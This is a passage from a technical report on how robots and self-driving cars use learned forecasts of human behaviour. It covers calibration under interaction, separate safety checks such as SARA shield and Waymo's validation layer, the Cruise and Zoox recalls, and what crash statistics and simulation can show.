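A network trained on these recordings will learn that B slows down 98% of the time when somebody pushes in. But a network like the Waymo research model receives no information about headlights. If a planner relied on the 98% and pushed in at all 1,000 merges, B would slow down in 65% of them (300 plus half of the other 700).

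The 98% accurately describes the recordings but fails as a forecast, because the planner no longer pushes in at the same kinds of moments as the human drivers did. More recordings of the same drivers would only bring the estimate closer to 98%. To find out what B does when the car pushes in without a signal, somebody has to push in that way on a road or a test track.

People also adapt to robots over weeks. Workers beside an arm that always stops early may get used to reaching past it. If engineers record this behaviour and then install a forecast that lets the arm keep moving for longer, the workers may still reach past it out of habit. The recordings were accurate when made, but they may not show how people behave around the changed arm.

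### When the planner searches for the best action

A planner with a world model makes matters worse because it searches for the action with the highest forecast score. An action can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the search favours these errors as well as good actions.

Suppose the car considers 20 ways of pushing into the gap, all of which would force B to brake dangerously. For each one, the model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting a smooth merge. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 looks smooth is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 candidates, it is over 99%. The planner then picks one that looks smooth, so a model that is 95% accurate on any single action can be wrong about nearly every action the planner chooses. In practice, errors for similar actions are related, which lowers these figures, but considering more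 candidates still makes such an error more likely.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the chosen actions. In the earlier merge example, the car should merge only if the chance of a collision is below about 0.6%. If the model estimates 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, the car will merge. Among many candidate merges, the planner tends to pick those where the model underestimates the risk in this way.

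Engineers can reduce the effect by limiting the search to actions that resemble recorded ones, or by scoring each action with several models and using the lowest score. Both methods make the robot more cautious, and the first also keeps it from finding useful actions unlike those recorded. The Waymo research planner, which follows a plan close to the average of its samples, should be less affected than a planner that follows the highest-scoring plan.

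World models also drift when the controller is fixed and nothing is searching for their mistakes. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used fixed controllers in tests on a simulated racing car, a balancing task and small real cars. One network forecast future camera images, and a second predicted from those images whether the system would stay safe. Small errors added up from one forecast image to the next, until the images no longer resembled the second network's training data and its risk estimates became unreliable. Adapting the second network to the forecast images, without new labels, reduced its false positives.

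### Calibrating while people react

The same difficulty is sharper for conformal prediction, because its mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption that the robot's own actions can violate. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The robot's plan depends on the size of the region around each pedestrian, but the right size depends on how pedestrians behave, which in turn depends on the plan.

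In one simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, but the forecast left out this reaction. The prediction region had a coverage target of 90%. Calibrating the region once and keeping it fixed gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage fell to nearly zero. The stated guarantee therefore failed, although this does not mean that the car kept hitting the pedestrian, who was backing away. Recalibrating after every change of plan was also not enough at first, because each calibration described the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan.

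Their own method adds an allowance for the next change:

next radius = radius that fits the latest data + largest reaction to the change of plan

The pedestrian's reaction to a change in the radius must have a known limit. Suppose the pedestrian's deviation can grow by at most half a metre for every metre by which the radius changes. The team starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres and finds in the first round of data that 0.6 metres would have been enough. Going straight to 0.6 would change the car's behaviour a lot, and the pedestrian could then deviate by more than 0.6 metres. The rule therefore sets the next radius at (0.6 + 0.5 × 2)/(1 + 0.5), or 1.07 metres. If 0.7 metres is enough in the next round, the radius falls to 0.82. In the simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

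The guarantee depends on that limit, on a starting radius that is already safe, and on reactions that change smoothly. People probably don't meet the last condition. In the merge, B keeps going until the car has moved far enough across and then brakes, so moving the car a few centimetres further can change B's later position by several metres. A limit that covered such a switch would be very large, but the update rule needs a limit below one metre per metre.

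In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. All the calibration methods avoided collisions, including the one that calibrated only once. The team attributes this to the other drones having learned together to avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the first drone changed its plan. The importance of interaction therefore depends on which other agents are present.

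Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that ignoring interaction can cause errors in either direction. They simulated two or three vehicles crossing a circle and compared a single calibration to about four rounds of driving, retraining and recalibrating. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| Method | Missed forecasts | Target | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
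|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0.3% | 15% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated rounds | 4.1% | 15% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 40.4% | 10% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated rounds | 7.1% | 10% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the regions from a single calibration were too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles that all used such regions, the regions missed the actual motion four times as often as intended. Testing only two vehicles would therefore have suggested that the method was too cautious. Any calibration was still far better than none. Without it, collisions occurred in 43% of runs with two vehicles and 35% with three.

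The regions do not always settle over repeated rounds. When Binny and Dixit recalibrated without retraining the forecaster and continued for more rounds, the regions for three vehicles began to change again. The robot also has to keep the same policy throughout each round, which took 250 recorded runs in this study and 1,000 in the car and pedestrian simulation.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that online adjustment, as in the method of Dixit and colleagues, needs too long a warm-up for a robot in a crowd. Its method instead simulates how people would respond to each candidate plan and computes prediction regions from the simulated movements. These regions are valid for the simulated people, so engineers still need recordings of real people responding to the robot to check whether the regions hold in a real crowd.

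Such recordings are easier to collect in a factory. The same workers return to the same cell each day, so engineers can begin with the worst-case distance, shorten it in small steps and recalibrate after each one. A car mostly encounters strangers, and its maker has to collect each round of recordings on public roads.

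## A separate safety check on the learned system

Error bounds, alarms and recalibration aim to make the forecast more trustworthy. Engineers can also leave the forecast unchanged and put a separate safety check between the planner and the motors. The learned part proposes a movement, and the check, which is usually much simpler, approves it or stops the robot. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Koopman and Wagner described this split for cars in 2016 and called the two parts the actuator and the monitor.

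Engineers like this design because they only have to prove that the check works. If it blocks every dangerous movement, a wrong forecast can cause nothing worse than a needless stop, however large and opaque the forecasting network is. This is true only if the sensors detect the person, the person stays within the assumed limits, the robot has a safe way to stop, and stopping does not itself hurt anyone.

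### One step and a full stop

SARA shield, the check for robot arms mentioned in earlier sections, comes from the Technical University of Munich. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe how it works. It runs once per control cycle, about every six milliseconds on their robot:

1. The software takes one cycle of the intended movement and adds a full stop along the same path.
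2. It computes the space the arm could occupy during that step and stop, and the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time at up to 1.6 m/s.
3. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm makes the step. If they do, the arm carries out the last stop that the software approved.

Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A hand can move 49 centimetres during the step and the stop, so the check approves the step if the hand is 49.5 centimetres from the space the arm needs. If the hand is a centimetre closer in the next cycle, the check rejects the new step, and the arm begins the stop approved six milliseconds earlier.

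The safety proof shows by induction that the arm always has an approved stop available. It has one at the start, and if it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next. At the start, the arm is at rest and can stay there. In any later cycle, an approved step comes with its own approved stop. After a rejected step, the arm follows the old stop, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everywhere the person could go until the arm came to rest.

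The proof assumes nothing about the planner. Even if a learned planner proposed swinging the arm through the worker's head in every cycle, the arm would stay where it was. The check uses a worst-case bound on the worker's motion, not a forecast of what the worker is likely to do.

### Contacts too gentle to hurt

An arm that must avoid every possible contact still stops often, so SARA shield also approves movements that could touch the person if the arm's kinetic energy on contact would be too low to cause injury. The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person against something. A hand caught between the gripper and the table takes the whole impact because it can't be pushed aside.

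The software rules out clamping if the gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the body part, or if every point of that part of the arm is moving away from the table. Some of the limits, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt tool | Sharp edge, person free to move | Sharp edge, person clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
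| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In one of the team's tests, the arm behaved like a 4.3-kilogram mass at the contact point. With that mass, the limits for a hand correspond to 0.48 m/s for a blunt tool, 0.42 m/s for an edge and 0.1 m/s for an edge that clamps the hand. A draft of ISO 10218-2 treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but at that speed the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for clamping with an edge. The limits for sharp tools are less certain than those for blunt tools because they come from experiments on substitutes for human tissue.

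To measure the effect on productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot arm. They then simulated the arm's movements among the recorded people under different safety rules.

| Safety rule | Share of its normal movement the arm completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
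| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that avoids any contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The recorded people could not react to the arm, but a test with a real arm and a live person gave similar figures, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the rule that avoids any contact. The team also pressed the arm, fitted with four different tool shapes, against a force-measuring device that imitated five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The team told the software where the "person" was in these tests, so the results confirm that it controls the arm's energy, but not that it can detect people.

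### Checks on the road

Carmakers and robotaxi companies describe similar designs in much less detail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the car's path and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software justified such measures by saying, "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

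Waymo's layer is more complex than SARA shield. The company calls it AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so a proof like the one above would not cover it. It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In the 2025 description, one component forecasts other road users, generates the car's path and supplies signals for validating that path, so an error in that component could affect both the proposal and the check. Waymo does not give figures in either post for how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous paths it misses.

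The robotaxi company Zoox uses a collision checker that runs its own perception and can veto a path the main system has planned, according to The Next Web (2026). Zoox (2026) also accepts that a risk estimate based on likelihood and severity does not cover rare emergencies, and it tests those separately in simulation, where the car has to do at least as well as a human driver. The chip maker NVIDIA sells driving software that pairs an end-to-end network with a conventional, safety-certified system for perception and planning. NVIDIA says the conventional system runs in parallel with the network in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

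### Braking on a learned alarm

UniAD is a research driving network that turns camera images into a path. Xiong and colleagues attached a small network called RiskMonitor to it without changing UniAD itself. RiskMonitor uses UniAD's internal numbers and its forecasts for other road users to estimate whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of somebody.

The team tested the combination in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images of dangerous situations. When the risk estimate passed a threshold, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. For comparison, the team tried a hand-written rule that brakes if the planned path overlaps one of UniAD's own forecasts. The table gives the share of each version's 1,000 runs that ended in a collision.

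| Situation | UniAD alone | Braking by the hand-written rule | Braking by RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Road user approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

RiskMonitor cut collisions by 62.9%. The hand-written rule achieved about three quarters of that reduction using only UniAD's existing outputs, so UniAD had often forecast the collisions it drove into.

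All the simulated situations are dangerous, so a needless stop has no penalty there. On recordings of ordinary driving, with a threshold that gave one false alarm every two minutes, the check caught 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision, depending on the planner. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. At that rate, a car that stopped for every alarm would make 120 needless emergency stops an hour. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for real roads, and the 50 minutes of test recordings are too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

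### Checks learned inside a world model

SARA shield needs a formula for what counts as harm, but some failures are hard to express as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It is hard to write down how sweets slide in a soft bag, so they trained a world model on recordings of the arm handling the bag and built the safety check inside that model.

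The check gives every situation a value:

V(now) = min( margin now, largest V(next) over all actions )

A network trained on labelled images computes the margin, which is negative once sweets have spilled. The world model predicts the next situation for each action. If the arm has just yanked up the closed end of the bag, the margin is still positive because nothing has fallen out yet. But every available action leads to a spill, so the largest next value is negative. The present value is the minimum of the two, so it is negative too. The check passes the planner's action if the value of the predicted next situation is above a threshold. Otherwise, the arm takes the action with the highest value.

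For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, the positions from which a collision is avoidable are known exactly. Starting from 250 of these positions, the check learned from images prevented a collision in 240 cases, and a learned check given the car's true position did so in 246. With the real robot arm and a deliberately poor planner, the check cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill, mostly a small one.

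A check built on a learned world model lacks the proof that SARA shield provides. SARA shield's worst-case bound is valid for any worker who moves slower than the speed limit it assumes, whether or not anyone has recorded that worker. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution to their equation would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. When they left right turns out of the recordings, the check classified positions as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error was cautious, but a world model that had never encountered a certain hazard could just as well lead the check to classify a dangerous position as safe.

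*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The software compares the world model's forecasts with what then happens, and uses the lowest safety value within a region around each forecast. The region grows after large errors, through the kind of online adjustment described in the previous section, so the method also reacts only after the model has been wrong.

A check that shares the planner's world model can also miss whatever the model leaves out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball steered through a maze with a randomly placed block that only the camera images showed. They compared checks that used the planner's internal numbers with one that had its own image network, and calibrated all of them to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

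| Source of the check's information | All dangerous actions accepted | Dangerous because of the block, accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate image network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three checks met the 2% target, but the first accepted nearly one in six of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Its world model had learned to forecast its own next internal state, which it could do well while ignoring the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first check never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the separate network did so in 86% of pairs. The separate network also refused about half as many safe actions, so independence did not reduce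 speed here. Mootz and colleagues tested one environment and one world model, and their 2% bound applies to the random actions in the recordings, not to those a planner would choose.

### People the check misses or underestimates

SARA shield's proof assumes that the position of every part of the worker's body is measured with a known maximum error. Thumm and colleagues measured these positions in the laboratory with a motion-tracking system. With ordinary cameras, a learned network has to find the body, and the proof does not cover anyone the network misses.

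A safety check is less effective if it shares a detector with the planner. Suppose a planner proposes one dangerous movement every 10,000 kilometres and the check catches 99% of them, letting through one every million kilometres. Now suppose that 15% of the dangerous proposals arise because the shared detector missed somebody, so the check misses them too. The system then lets through one dangerous movement every 63,000 kilometres. The 15% is realistic for research planners, since 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions in the tests on recorded driving involved an object the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor still recognised some of these collisions from the planner's internal numbers, but fewer than when the planner had detected the object.

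The assumed limits on human movement can also be too low. The 2024 version of SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s for the whole body, while ISO 13855 gives 2.0 m/s for the upper limbs. In the example above, a hand at the higher speed would cover 61 centimetres instead of 49. The robot arm would already be braking when the hand arrived, so the collision would be milder than without a check.

Thumm and colleagues also assume that workers do not actively move into a contact that would hurt them. They need this assumption because, even if the robot is standing still, a 0.6-kilogram hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 joules allowed for a hand.

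### When no safe stop is available

The induction starts with the robot at rest and always leads back to rest, so being at rest has to be safe. This is nearly always true for a robot arm, except when it stops with a hand pinned under the gripper, because the hand stays pinned. SARA shield limits only the initial impact. In the team's tests, a separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor within a tenth of a second, limited the pressure that followed.

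On a road, stopping often isn't enough to prevent a collision. More than half of the head-on situations still ended in a collision when RiskMonitor braked, because a car that stops in front of an oncoming vehicle is still in its way. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may also be closer than the stopping distance, so the car has no approved stop when its sensors first detect them.

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car for such late detections. When its software predicts a collision, it generates several braking and steering manoeuvres that stay within the lane and estimates the risk of each from an uncertain forecast of the pedestrian's path. The car then carries out the least risky one, which may be to continue as planned. In their tests, steering avoided some collisions that braking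 alone could not. But the choice between swerving and braking still depends on a forecast of where the pedestrian will go.

### When stopping does harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that its car steered slightly right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian before stopping. The software misread the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian forward.

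The car had already stopped, the state assumed to be safe in the induction argument, and it did further harm by moving again. Cruise had programmed the pull-over because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. SARA shield tests every restart like any other movement. The pedestrian had just been on the ground directly ahead of the car, so if Cruise's software had tested the pull-over against that last known position, it should have rejected the movement.

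Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover that many miles in 5 to 50 weeks.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) later described a related fault, in which a stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. Zoox noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but it would not help someone who fell beside the car without being hit.

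Stopping too hard can also injure people. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise in December 2022 after three reports of vehicles hitting its cars from behind when they braked hard, all with a safety driver on board. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covers 1,194 cars, gives three possible causes. The software could wrongly forecast the path of someone following closely, the car's sensors could become less precise at short range, or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and NHTSA asked for the recall so that it could close the inquiry.

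Zoox recalled its software in March 2025 because it might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", as NHTSA quotes the company. NHTSA counted four collisions in its inquiry, three of them with injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

In these cases, the wrong forecast led to the same response that a check falls back on. An arm that stops because of a false alarm loses a few seconds of work, but a car that does so on a motorway can cause a crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with another car 30 metres behind, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

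| Braking of the car in front | What happens behind |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | The following car hits it at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | The gap shrinks by about 5 metres |

Under RSS, the driver behind is too close and would be at fault, but people do drive like this. A road check therefore has to limit braking to the gentlest that still avoids the danger ahead, which means also accounting for traffic behind. Stopping in the lane would still leave the car in the path of faster traffic, so a safe stop on a motorway usually ends on the hard shoulder or at an exit. The car drives hundreds of metres to get there, and the software has to check that drive as well.

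### How far a forecast may loosen the check

A learned forecast does the least harm when the safety check does not depend on it, as in the Milan experiment, where a forecast error only wasted time. If the check uses the forecast, the forecast can make it assume that a person can reach a smaller region, and the robot then passes closer or faster than the worst-case bound allows. The forecast's errors then become errors in the check, even if calibration limits them to a stated rate.

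Engineers can also relax a safety check by allowing harmless contact. In Thumm and colleagues' experiments with SARA shield, this raised the arm's output from 59.2% to 92.6% without any forecast of what the worker would do. If engineers then add a learned forecast, the energy limit can still ensure that a wrong forecast leads to a bump rather than an injury.

A car has no such margin. Touching a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 1 m/s involves about 34 joules, some twenty times the limit for the chest. Any speed that a forecast allows above the worst-case speed therefore risks injury, and the risk grows quickly with the excess. For example, a pedestrian could step into the road 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6.9 m/s², as in the earlier examples.

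| Speed of the car | Impact speed if the pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|
| 31 km/h | None, it stops in time |
| 36 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 44 km/h |

If a car relies on a forecast that the pedestrian will wait and drives just 5 km/h faster, it risks hitting the pedestrian at 20 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, so a car that needs a couple more metres to stop is still moving fast when it reaches the pedestrian. If the forecast is wrong about one waiting pedestrian in 100,000, a fleet that passes 100,000 of them a day at 36 km/h would hit one a day.

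## What road miles and simulation can show

Error bounds and safety checks depend on assumptions about people, detectors and brakes. Operating records test all these assumptions at once by showing how often robots hurt people. But serious accidents are rare, so a convincing record takes millions of hours or miles, and developers want an answer before they launch. They therefore also test in simulation, where the results depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

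### Counting hours without an accident

Suppose a robot causes accidents at random, at a steady rate of λ an hour. The chance of none in n hours is

P(none in n hours) = e^(−λ·n)

If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of such failures is below about 3/n per hour. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a system with a rate of 3/n would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of running n hours without a failure. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, the upper end of the PFH_D range for level d, therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would need nine months.

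One accident raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Even a robot whose true accident rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an accident. The formula assumes that the robots, their software and their surroundings stay the same throughout the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. It used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

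| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

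Waymo has since driven about that far with no human driver, mostly with paying customers. Its online safety data list 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet was adding nearly four million miles a week and probably passed 275 million in early July.

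Kalra and Paddock's first test requires driving a set distance without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

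| Worst outcome for anyone involved | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in graphs, so the intervals in the table come from a standard calculation that uses the counts and treats the human rate as exactly known.

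Waymo's researchers have also published a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than among human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on few miles.

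These studies all have to compare company reports, which include even trivial contacts, with human crash records, which miss many crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore judged from each company report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. If they had counted 50% more crashes, the reduction would have been 53% instead of 68%. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

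In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The second figure partly addresses a common objection that the bar is too low, because average human drivers include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo with average drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

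No comparable count exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But even if drink, distraction or tiredness caused half of the 58 expected serious crashes, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer than the remaining 29, so this objection does not eliminate its advantage in serious crashes.

The mix of roads also matters. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites a study of one company's expansion in San Francisco. As its cars moved into denser districts, the human crash rate in the places they drove rose to more than 30% above the county average. Waymo adjusts its baseline for location but cannot adjust it for time of day, because the public mileage data are yearly averages. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little, and none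 of its cities gets much snow.

### Software that changes during the count

Waymo combines the miles driven on every software release. This gives a fair picture of the service's record so far, but its cars will be running the newest release, which may perform differently.

If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.35 per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 12 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at 95% confidence, the criteria Kalra and Paddock use. That would take three weeks at the fleet's 2026 pace. Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious injuries would take some 700 million miles, or more than three years, and Waymo would replace the release long before then.

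IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their miles. Its president, David Harkey, said current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### The simulated driver behind the 14 mph claim

Waymo says its car hit the girl in Santa Monica at under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a simulated driver. Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

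*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how this driver's response time is set. Researchers fitted a straight line to the responses of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began:

response time = a + b · (time the surprising event takes to unfold)

People respond faster to sudden events. Waymo can make the simulated driver quicker or slower by changing the parameter *a*, much like picking a different percentile of human drivers. After the response time, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the driver brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum and can also steer.

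At such short range, small changes in response time greatly change the impact speed. If both the car and the simulated driver braked at a constant 7 m/s², an impact at 14 mph for the driver and 6 mph for the car would mean that the driver began braking 0.3 seconds later. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the driver would have hit the girl at 12 mph, and with 0.4 seconds at nearly 16.

The comparison also assumes that the human driver approached at 17 mph, the Waymo car's speed. With the same 0.3-second delay, a driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped at about the point of impact. The 14 mph figure therefore supports Waymo's claim that its car reacted quickly, but it is not evidence of whether a careful driver would have been going slower outside a school.

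In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer simulated driver called ReD ("Reference Driver"), which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. An earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), compared the model with 52 people in a driving simulator. The team used only each person's first response, 26 for each kind of conflict, because people expected trouble after that. By the rule of three, about one driver in nine could still react in a way that none of the 26 did.

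### Why fleet results do not grade the forecast

Waymo's crash record is good evidence about the whole system, including the detector, planner, brakes, safety check and the staff who advise the car remotely. The forecaster could get worse without changing the crash rate if the safety check caught its errors, and improving the forecaster might make no visible difference.

Little of the reduction in crashes can be traced to the forecast, as a breakdown by crash type shows. Waymo had 2 injury crashes involving a single vehicle, against 72 expected from human drivers. In such crashes there is mostly nobody whose movements the car could forecast, so the reduction probably comes from not driving drunk and staying on the road. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. Forecasts of crossing traffic surely help there, but so do sensors that cover every direction and stopping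 at red lights.

Rear-end crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This count includes crashes in which another car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind, and it does not separate those caused by needless braking, which a bad forecast could trigger, from those caused by the other driver's carelessness. To evaluate the forecasts, engineers would have to compare them, using the logs, with what people did, especially in near misses.

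### Replay and simulated road users

Simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. The simplest kind is replay, in which nobody reacts to the software.

Replay works best when the software drives much as the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car kept a steady speed with another car 20 metres behind it, and the new software brakes gently at 2 m/s² for a cyclist. After 4.5 seconds, it has fallen 20 metres behind the recorded position, and the following car drives into it, though a real driver would have slowed down. Replay also hides real dangers, because a recorded pedestrian can't be startled by the new software's driving and step back into the path of another car.

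Waymo tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The test included only situations in which human drivers had crashed, so it could not reveal crashes that the software would cause in situations a human would handle easily.

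Engineers can also insert a hazard into an ordinary recording, as *ReactBench-AD* (2026) does to test whether learned driving models react. When the hazard was half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision in 22% of the cases in one test set and 28% in the other. Unless testers check for such cases, they will blame the software for collisions that no driver could have prevented by braking.

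In reactive simulation, the other road users follow hand-written rules or learned models. Hand-written rules, such as keeping a set gap to the car in front, are easy to inspect but make simulated people behave too much alike, as the unrealistically passive traffic in the nuPlan tests showed. Learned models work the same way as the forecasting networks described earlier, and they behave more like the people in recordings.

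A learned simulator can also generate sensor data. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can use it to create scenes that the fleet has rarely encountered, such as extreme weather, and test the detector along with the forecast and planner.

### When the simulator shares the forecast's mistakes

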